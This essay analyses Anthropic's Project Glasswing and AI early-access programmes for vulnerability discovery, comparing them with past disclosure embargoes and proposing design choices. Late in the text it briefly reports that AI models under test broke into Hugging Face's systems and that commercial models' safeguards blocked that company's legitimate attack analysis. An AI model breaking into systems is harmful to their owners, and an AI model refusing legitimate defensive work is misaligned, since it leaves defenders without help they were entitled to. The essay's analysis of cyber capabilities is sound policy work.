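Anthropic's first rule followed common industry practice. Anthropic said in the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would publish a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one came out sooner. Suppose Anthropic finds and reports a flaw in Pixread on 1 September. If the maintainers do nothing, Anthropic publishes it on 30 November. If they release a patch on 15 September, Anthropic publishes the flaw around 30 October, which gives users about six weeks to install the patch.

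Anthropic will shorten these periods for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027. It aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if that is earlier (*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic will usually hold back the full technical details for 30 days after the patch. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

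A shorter deadline makes sense if other people are finding the same flaws. At the lower of the two illustrative rates of independent rediscovery used earlier, two finds a year, cutting the secrecy period from three months to one reduces the chance of a second find from 39% to 15%. At the higher rate, two finds a month, the chance falls only from 99.8% to 86%. The shorter deadline therefore helps most with software that few others are searching.

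Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on maintainers who can't keep up. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Unless patching speeds up, either more flaws will become public without a fix or Anthropic will often have to make exceptions. It may already have been doing so. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished, with 168 more due to reach it soon.

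The early rules on sharing findings were also strict, and Anthropic relaxed them. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. This was sensible, because a partner that finds a flaw in a shared library can't protect its own users properly unless the library's maintainers hear about it.

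### Google's and OpenAI's programmes

On 2 September, Google announced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other defenders early access to its cyber models, starting with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports over 650 partners, far more than Glasswing had in June. Google said it prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them when developing the model. That would make wide access less risky, although a model that finds flaws well is still useful to an attacker.

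OpenAI's trusted-access programme lets vetted security professionals use less restricted versions of its models. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI published a plan to expand the programme.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a commercial problem with early access. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are partners of both Anthropic and Google, so a small rival may face competitors with two advantages that it can't buy. OpenSSL's old ban on using early notice as a selling point would be harder to apply to AI models, because a company that uses a better model will probably have a better product even if it never mentions the model.

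### What governments were told and what they wanted

Unlike Intel with Meltdown, Anthropic was already talking to US officials about Mythos when it announced Glasswing. But in April Axios reported that even CISA, the US cyber security agency, had no access to the model.

In a letter dated 13 May, 35 members of Congress from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They cited the Axios report and two others. One of the other two said that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access. The second, published two weeks after the launch, said that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through a contractor's systems.

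Latta had also signed the House committee's 2018 letter about Meltdown and Spectre, which came after the secret was out. In May 2026 most of the flaws were still secret, and more than 99% of those Anthropic had found by 7 April had been unpatched at that time. The members therefore asked the government for a plan. Their seven requests included:

- a process for receiving large numbers of AI-found flaws, removing duplicates and deciding which to fix first
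- early access, free or at reduced cost, for open-source maintainers, non-profit security groups and makers of widely used software
- a voluntary framework for early access, with rules on who qualifies, what they may do and how they lose access
- help for critical infrastructure operators in testing and installing patches
- rules on which findings to publish, which to share only with vetted defenders, and which to keep within government

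They also wanted a list of laws that Congress might need to change and plans for handling sudden jumps in what models can do. They asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

The request to help operators install patches may be the most useful, because even if Anthropic gives a water company a model, somebody still has to test each patch on old equipment and decide when to switch the equipment off.

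Other governments wanted information more than access. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had asked for a briefing on what Mythos had found in financial systems.

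In June the US government used a much stronger power, an export control directive, to suspend all access to Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released successors to both by early September. Since October, Anthropic and the US government have jointly reviewed every application for Specialized Access. The government used to be told about the programme and now helps choose who is in it. That may improve the checks on American applicants, but a foreign electricity company might reasonably hesitate to describe its weakest systems to the US government.

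### Whether access helped the firms that had it

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier wrote that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Independent tests, however, show Mythos ahead of other models, at least at exploiting flaws. In a US government test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model. Tests that separate finding flaws from exploiting them are rarer.

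Mosk compared 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. For each group, he measured how the number of published flaws changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it. If both counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth is the effect of access. Chinese firms are a useful comparison because they make many similar products and Anthropic never gave them access. He included Russian firms only in a side test, where nine of them added ten flaws to the data and did not change the result.

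| Outcome | Change after the launch | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150% | Chinese firms |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Down by about two thirds, from 1.4% | Chinese firms |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | No clear change | 26 large firms outside China |
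| Flaws that outside researchers found in these firms' code | Down 57% for someone who had worked only on it | Researchers who had not worked on it |

The rise in disclosures is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Mosk found a rise of only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, which are more like the Glasswing firms than the Chinese firms are. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months. The later months include newer Anthropic models that Chinese firms couldn't use either, so Mythos Preview may not account for the whole rise.

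The best evidence that Mythos helped is the rise in flaws found by firms' own staff. The average Glasswing firm published about four of these a month before it had access to the model, and 32 a month afterwards. This increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise in published flaws, however. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, even though independent researchers didn't have Mythos.

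Those outsiders were mostly newcomers. The 57% fall applies to people who were already finding flaws in 2024, and Mosk suggests they moved away because the firms' own teams were now competing with them. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, so some of the benefit may have spread to firms without access. The numbers per person are small, though. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, the fall is about one flaw every two years, and part of it may have begun before the launch.

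The share of flaws exploited can fall even when attackers exploit just as many. For example, 13 firms that each publish 29 flaws a month publish about 380 in total. If attackers exploit six or seven of those, the share is 1.7%. If the firms publish twice as many and attackers still exploit six or seven, the share halves. This is roughly what Mosk found. He calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms had access.

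The extra disclosures didn't bring a surge of attacks, which is still good news. Removing flaws before attackers find them may also prevent later attacks. Mosk notes that most of the exploits attackers used between April and September probably predated the launch, so any such benefit would take longer to appear.

He found no sign that patching had slowed. Firms took about as long as before to fix flaws that one outside programme reported to them, and Linux distributions still typically shipped fixes within a day of publication. But he could only study fixed and published flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about a month, while his estimates imply around 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, so many flaws had probably yet to be fixed or published. He also couldn't see whether users installed the patches, and installation was the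 slowest step after both the DNS flaw and Heartbleed.

### Why VulnCheck counted so few fixes

The security firm VulnCheck was much gloomier in the same month, calling the number of fixes "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity had studied Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software. Poireault (2026) gives the full breakdown as of 2 November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

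| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Mosk counted published flaws in the products of 13 large organisations, whoever found them, whereas VulnCheck counted flaws that Anthropic found, mostly in other people's projects. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that anything Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own software never appears in the ledger. The Hacker News reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning up to October. On those figures, the ledger covers only a few per cent of the flaws found.

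A large company can tell its own engineers to patch its code, while an open-source project often has to wait for a volunteer. Patching could therefore go well at Microsoft and badly in a small library that Microsoft uses.

VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair because most of the findings are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has heard about. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, the ledger marks about 4% as fixed. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day gives a better figure of 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%.

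Anthropic doesn't explain the gap between 217 and 629. The ledger may lag behind actual fixes, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and reveals most details only when the disclosure period ends. VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Even so, 12% is low, and at least some of the other 88% are real flaws still present in users' software.

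According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that turned out to match another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck's Garrity also misread the sudden rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. Anthropic's explanation is less alarming for security but not much better for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates to them. Other evidence gives Garrity's worry some support. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

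The reports also vary in quality. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high-severity or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner, launched by Anthropic in October, that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner but have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, gave results for 34 of the reports he received. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine had not yet been assessed.

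## Deciding what an AI programme can take from the three cases

Project Glasswing applied the basic idea of an embargo to an AI model by giving it first to those who could fix software flaws. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the project in many respects "exactly the kind of responsible disclosure" that researchers had long wanted, but they thought the public had too little information to judge the results.

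The argument from precedent is that early notice has worked for software flaws, so early access should work for AI models. It depends on five premises, which are reconstructed here rather than taken from any one source.

1. A head start lets defenders act before attackers can.
2. A few recipients can protect most users.
3. The secret, or the restriction, lasts long enough.
4. There is a definite remedy and an end date.
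5. Those left out are no worse off than if everyone had got the information, or the model, at once.

### Can defenders act before attackers?

An embargo can give software suppliers time to prepare a fix before the public learns of a flaw, as it did for the DNS vendors in 2008 and the Linux distributors in June 2014. If an attacker already knows of the flaw, this head start comes too late for that attacker's victims, but secrecy still stops other attackers from exploiting it before there is a patch.

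With a model, recipients have much more to do. They must find the flaws, write and test the patches and get users to install them before attackers have a comparable model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the chance that a recipient does this in time as μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the average rate at which recipients put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers get a comparable model, and τ is how long the developer keeps the model restricted. The table applies the formula to a one-year restriction, using illustrative rates from the paper.

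| | Attackers need 3 months on average | Attackers need about 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients need about 5 months on average | 38% | 70% |
| Recipients need 24 months | 11% | 26% |

If recipients need 24 months and attackers need three, even a permanent restriction would succeed only 11% of the time. The developer would do better to help recipients patch faster.

A more serious worry is that the model may be better at attacking software than at repairing it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five private software environments, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers before. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. After a repair had stopped the first exploit, another exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods. For some software, then, Just Security's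 *Too Dangerous to Deploy* is too generous when it argues that defenders can use such a model to patch almost as readily as attackers can use it to hack, and that this makes cyber security unusually well suited to selective access.

But if attackers have the advantage when both sides use the same model, that is a reason to give it to defenders first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue this using a game between one attacker and one defender. The attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. A better model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still tends to finish first. When only the defender has Mythos Preview for the first 24 weeks, the frequency of attacks in the game falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

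The 24 weeks shouldn't be taken literally. The estimates of what each model can do came from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts, and the best length depends on an assumed penalty for delay. The game has only one defender, who always gets early access, so it can't show what happens to defenders without it.

The best real evidence comes from Mosk. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited fell, mostly because a smaller share were zero-days, which here means flaws that attackers were already using when they became public. The chance that a published flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. This is consistent with the Glasswing firms finding flaws before attackers did, but both falls could partly reflect the larger number of published flaws.

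A head start also helps less if the supply of flaws never runs out. *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, from the newsletter MTS, argues that it does run out, because Mythos found one 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and not a thousand. This is weak evidence, since Mythos may have missed others. MTS suggests a better test, which is to see how many flaws the next generation of models finds in code that defenders have already searched with AI.

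### How many users a few recipients can protect

Early notice to a short list of Linux distributors could have covered most of the web servers affected by Heartbleed, but not the affected printers, firewalls and storage devices.

Glasswing had the same strength and gap. Its first partners included the makers of the main operating systems and browsers. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start there, because models like Mythos do best on software that resembles their training data, which is mostly widely used software. They were more worried about industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. Mythos may find few flaws in these on its own, but an attacker who knows the equipment could guide it. They wanted academic researchers and specialists in these fields to have access as well.

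Other commentators made similar complaints about small organisations. Cathy Gellis, in Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), asked what would happen to local dentists, hospitals and town councils, which often run old systems they can't afford to replace. Just Security expected some small organisations to move to cloud services run by companies with early access. They might be safer there, but more of the world's security would then depend on a few large firms.

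These critics are right about specialised and outdated software but less right about other software. A dentist also uses Windows and a web browser, and gets the patches for both without access to Mythos. Linux distributions without access kept shipping fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws about as quickly as before. So a few recipients can protect most users of shared software, but they cannot protect a hospital scanner that only its manufacturer can patch.

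### How long a restriction lasts

An embargo can achieve most of its purpose even if it ends early. Details of all three flaws came out before the planned date, but the DNS flaw stayed secret long enough for most vendors to finish their patches.

News that a model exists is the least harmful of three things that people might call a leak. In 2008 Pieter de Boer worked out the DNS flaw within about two days of learning that there was one, but nobody can build a frontier AI model that quickly after hearing that it is possible. The news may still encourage rivals, and attackers can learn from it that the partners' next patches are worth studying.

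Unauthorised use is worse, as when outsiders reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor. A developer has an advantage over the organiser of an embargo, because it can close the account and, if it keeps records, see what the intruders did. It loses that advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and runs a copy elsewhere. Gellis wrote that Mythos's software had leaked, though without the model itself. The article she linked to was about the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that leak didn't let anyone use Mythos.

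Finally, someone may disclose what the model has found, which is an ordinary embargo leak. Closing an account doesn't help once the attacker has the information, so users need the patch.

A restriction can also fail without a leak if a rival developer builds a model with the same ability, just as an embargo can fail if someone else independently discovers the flaw. This happened to Mythos after about three weeks, at least on some tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation published on 30 April, in which another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. The other model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

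How much this matters depends on what the rival developer does next. If it restricts access to its model, it is like the Graz researchers who rediscovered Meltdown and kept quiet, but if it publishes the weights, it is more like someone publishing an exploit, because anyone with enough computing power can then use the model unmonitored.

Open-weight models were close behind by the summer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. It completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. Commey cites a July estimate by the UK institute that leading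 open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

Anthropic had expected similar abilities to spread within six to eighteen months, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Even four months is plenty of time to patch a browser, but a water company that has to replace old control equipment needs far longer.

### One fact or a continuing ability

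An embargo keeps one flaw secret until the fix comes out. The fix may be incomplete, as the DNS patch was, and operators may take months to install it. But the recipients of early notice lose their advantage on the release date, because everyone else can then read about the flaw and get the available fix.

Early access to a model gives recipients an ability that they keep using. No patch can remove the need for it, because there will always be new code to search. The model can find many flaws, and each needs its own embargo, with its own list of people to tell and its own release date. However, the developer can monitor how recipients use the model, limit what they do with it and withdraw access. No embargo offers this control, because a company that has been told about a flaw, as Cloudflare was about Heartbleed, can't be made to forget it.

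Early access to an AI model has no natural end, so somebody has to choose one. About two months after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted for approved defenders. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that a company about to sell shares to the public was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely. Commercial pressure could also lead a developer to restrict a model for too long, because, as Commey points out, the restriction protects its subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer.

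The developer could instead tie the end of early access to results. Commey suggests milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of the open-source code that others depend on. Milestones are a good substitute for a release date, provided the developer announces them at the start. If it chooses them later, it can pick ones that suit its sales plans.

### Whether those left out are worse off

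Under a well-run embargo, people outside the group usually lose little, because they can get a fix on the release date. Immediate publication would leave them with nothing to install. Joyent was an exception because it had to start from scratch in January 2018.

According to Commey, restricting an AI model helps attackers relative to defenders if attackers can get a substitute sooner than defenders can. A spy agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or train its own model on a restricted model's answers, but a small hospital supplier can't do any of these.

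That still doesn't make immediate release better. Many less capable attackers have no substitute either, and releasing the model would give them nearly its full benefit. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, continued restriction in 18% and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions, but they show that a head start isn't automatically the best choice for the people left out of it.

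Sometimes a defender has access to a good model and still can't use it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, as Commey recounts. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A hospital in the same position might not have had anyone who could set that up.

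Excluded companies also have to compete with firms that have a better model. A year with a better model might change which company leads a market, while early notice of one flaw seldom does. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, notes that others have asked whether selective access to models breaks competition law.

This premise applies less well to AI models than the other four do. An organisation excluded from an embargo eventually gets the fix, but one excluded from a restricted model benefits only if somebody with access looks at the software it uses and tells the right people.

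### A flaw in a library that others also use

Suppose the content network that uses Pixread, the imaginary image library, has access to a restricted model, but Pixread's two maintainers, the volunteer Linux distribution and the hospital supplier don't. The network's engineers use the model to search Pixread for flaws and find that an attacker can take over a server with a malformed picture.

| Day | The flaw | Access to the model |
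|---|---|---|
| 0 | The network tells Pixread's maintainers privately | The network has access and the others don't |
| 4 | The maintainers finish a patch and tell the distributors and the hospital supplier | No change |
| 8 | Everyone who knows about the flaw still has to keep quiet | A thief steals an engineer's password, and the developer suspends the network's account |
| 14 | The fixes come out and the embargo ends | The network gets its access back |
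| 15 | Users start installing the fixes | The network finds another flaw, which needs a new embargo |

The maintainers can't use the model to check the report on day 0, so the network should send them a picture that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a tested patch. From day 4, this is an ordinary embargo, because the volunteers and the hospital supplier need to know about the flaw but don't need the model to ship the fix.

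Suspending the account on day 8 stops the thief from searching for more flaws, but it doesn't protect anyone from the flaw the network has already found. If the thief may have read the report, the maintainers should release the patch as soon as they can.

Suppose the network finds ten flaws in Pixread at once. If finds are independent and occur at the lower illustrative rate used earlier, two a year for each flaw, the chance that someone else finds at least one of the ten within 14 days is about 54%, compared with 7% for a single flaw. The maintainers should therefore fix the two or three most dangerous flaws first, publish those fixes and ask the network for help with the others, rather than hold all ten for one big release.

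This requires the network to share its findings, but not its access. Anthropic's original rules on sharing were therefore a bigger problem for outsiders than the short list of partners.

### Choices for a programme's designer

The recommendations in this table are inferences from the three cases and from Glasswing's first eight months. Several commentators support some of the recommendations, but none proposes all of them.

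| Choice | Case that supports it | Why it might not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose recipients by whom they protect | Heartbleed, when Facebook heard before most distributors | Nobody knows in advance whose software contains the flaws that a model will find |
| Keep places for distributors and small maintainers | OpenSSL's June 2014 release, when distributors found two faults in the patches | Distributors can package a fix without using the model |
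| Use a neutral coordinator | Meltdown and Spectre, when nobody was responsible for the full list of whom to tell | One coordinator may not cope with thousands of findings |
| Decide early what to tell governments | Meltdown and Spectre, when CERT/CC had to write its advice in a hurry | A government can order a developer to withdraw a model |
| Publish the criteria for access | Heartbleed, when early notice depended largely on personal contacts | Attackers could use a detailed list to choose whom to break into |
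| Plan for an early end | Heartbleed, when a second discovery forced OpenSSL to publish at once | No patch can make up for the loss of a restriction |
| Measure installed fixes | The DNS flaw and Heartbleed, when outsiders could see who had patched | Outsiders can't detect most flaws from a distance |

**Recipients.** A programme that ranks applicants only by number of users will pick much the same large companies each time. It could reserve some places for people in specialised fields, such as medical devices and industrial control, who know the equipment and can reach its manufacturers. This would be a modest version of what Schneier and Lie asked for. A reader of their essay objected that wider access brings more risk of misuse, for instance when professors share their access with students. This is a fair objection to handing out copies of a model, but a weaker one to monitored accounts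 that the developer can close.

**Distributors and maintainers.** Unlike maintainers, distributors mainly need early notice of what the model finds, on the same terms as for any other flaw. That notice should be guaranteed, because goodwill is unreliable. The BSD projects, which make free operating systems, had relationships with many of the vendors involved in Meltdown and Spectre, yet they learned of the flaws only about eleven days before the embargo broke, according to LWN.

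Small maintainers need time to use the model as well as access to it. In Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the company, argued that writing and testing a good patch still takes human time, even when AI suggests the fix. She wants governments to pay the open-source maintainers who do the work. A programme that offers volunteers free access but no money may only give them more reports to handle.

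The United States has already tried to provide **a coordinator**. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse meant to check reports of flaws, remove duplicates and help decide what to fix first. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the clearinghouse could turn a flood of AI reports into something useful. But it can prevent duplicated work only among those who take part, and a central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for attackers. Three private efforts to coordinate or fix flaws had started in June, one of them at the Linux Foundation, so maintainers could end up with several coordinators.

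Gold Eagle also isn't as neutral as a French or Indian company would want. An independent body would be easier to trust, and attackers would gain less by breaking into it, if it kept only a list of contacts, a record of who has been told what, and as few technical details as possible. It could pass reports straight to the maintainers and delete its own copies after the release.

**Governments.** The main question with an embargoed flaw is whether to tell a government at all, but with an AI model, a government may also decide who can use it. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from American users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic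 restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later.

Moussouris wrote on the Luta Security site that the shutdown inconvenienced Chinese developers but did not slow them down, and that defenders were still being held back. Two weeks is short, but a recipient halfway through checking its systems would have had to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A programme could help by telling recipients which government can cut off their access and what they could still use if that happened.

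The designer should also separate what a government learns about the model's abilities from what it learns about unpatched flaws. Officials need to know about the abilities early so they can prepare. They rarely need the details of every flaw, and some agencies might want to keep flaws secret to use them for spying. Gellis argues that hoarding flaws makes even less sense now, because rivals with similar models will find them too. The argument is good, but a developer shouldn't rely on every agency accepting it.

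Schneier and Lie's main complaint was that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. The company would keep that power if it published its criteria for early access, but rejected applicants could at least check whether it had followed its own rules. Schneier and Lie also called for independent audits and for companies to publish overall performance figures, including false-alarm rates. A company can do all of this without naming its smaller or more vulnerable recipients.

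A programme with open applications need not be tiny. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to extend its identity-verification scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

A programme needs two emergency plans in case the restricted period ends early, one that tightens access and one that widens it. If someone steals access, the developer should suspend accounts and establish which findings the thief saw. If a rival publishes a comparable model, keeping defenders out no longer achieves much, so the developer should quickly admit more of them and release any finished patches sooner. Commey lists four events that should reopen the decision: new foreign open-weight models, a sharp fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and recipients failing to deploy the protection they promised.

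Luta Security cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. In most of those cases, a patch existed but the victim hadn't installed it. Counting the flaws that a model finds, or even the patches that vendors publish, therefore leaves out whether fixes are installed, and much of the harm happens when they aren't. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* adds that if a programme is completely closed, the public can't tell whether the model reduced the total security work or just moved it to maintainers.

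The developer could judge the programme by a sample of flaws, because nobody could track thousands of them on every machine. Before the programme starts, it could choose 50 recently patched flaws that scanners can safely detect from outside, and record how many machines still have them after 30 and 90 days. It could then do the same for 50 flaws the model found. If the second group takes just as long to disappear, the programme has found more flaws without getting fixes to users any faster, and its next grant should probably go to the people who install patches.
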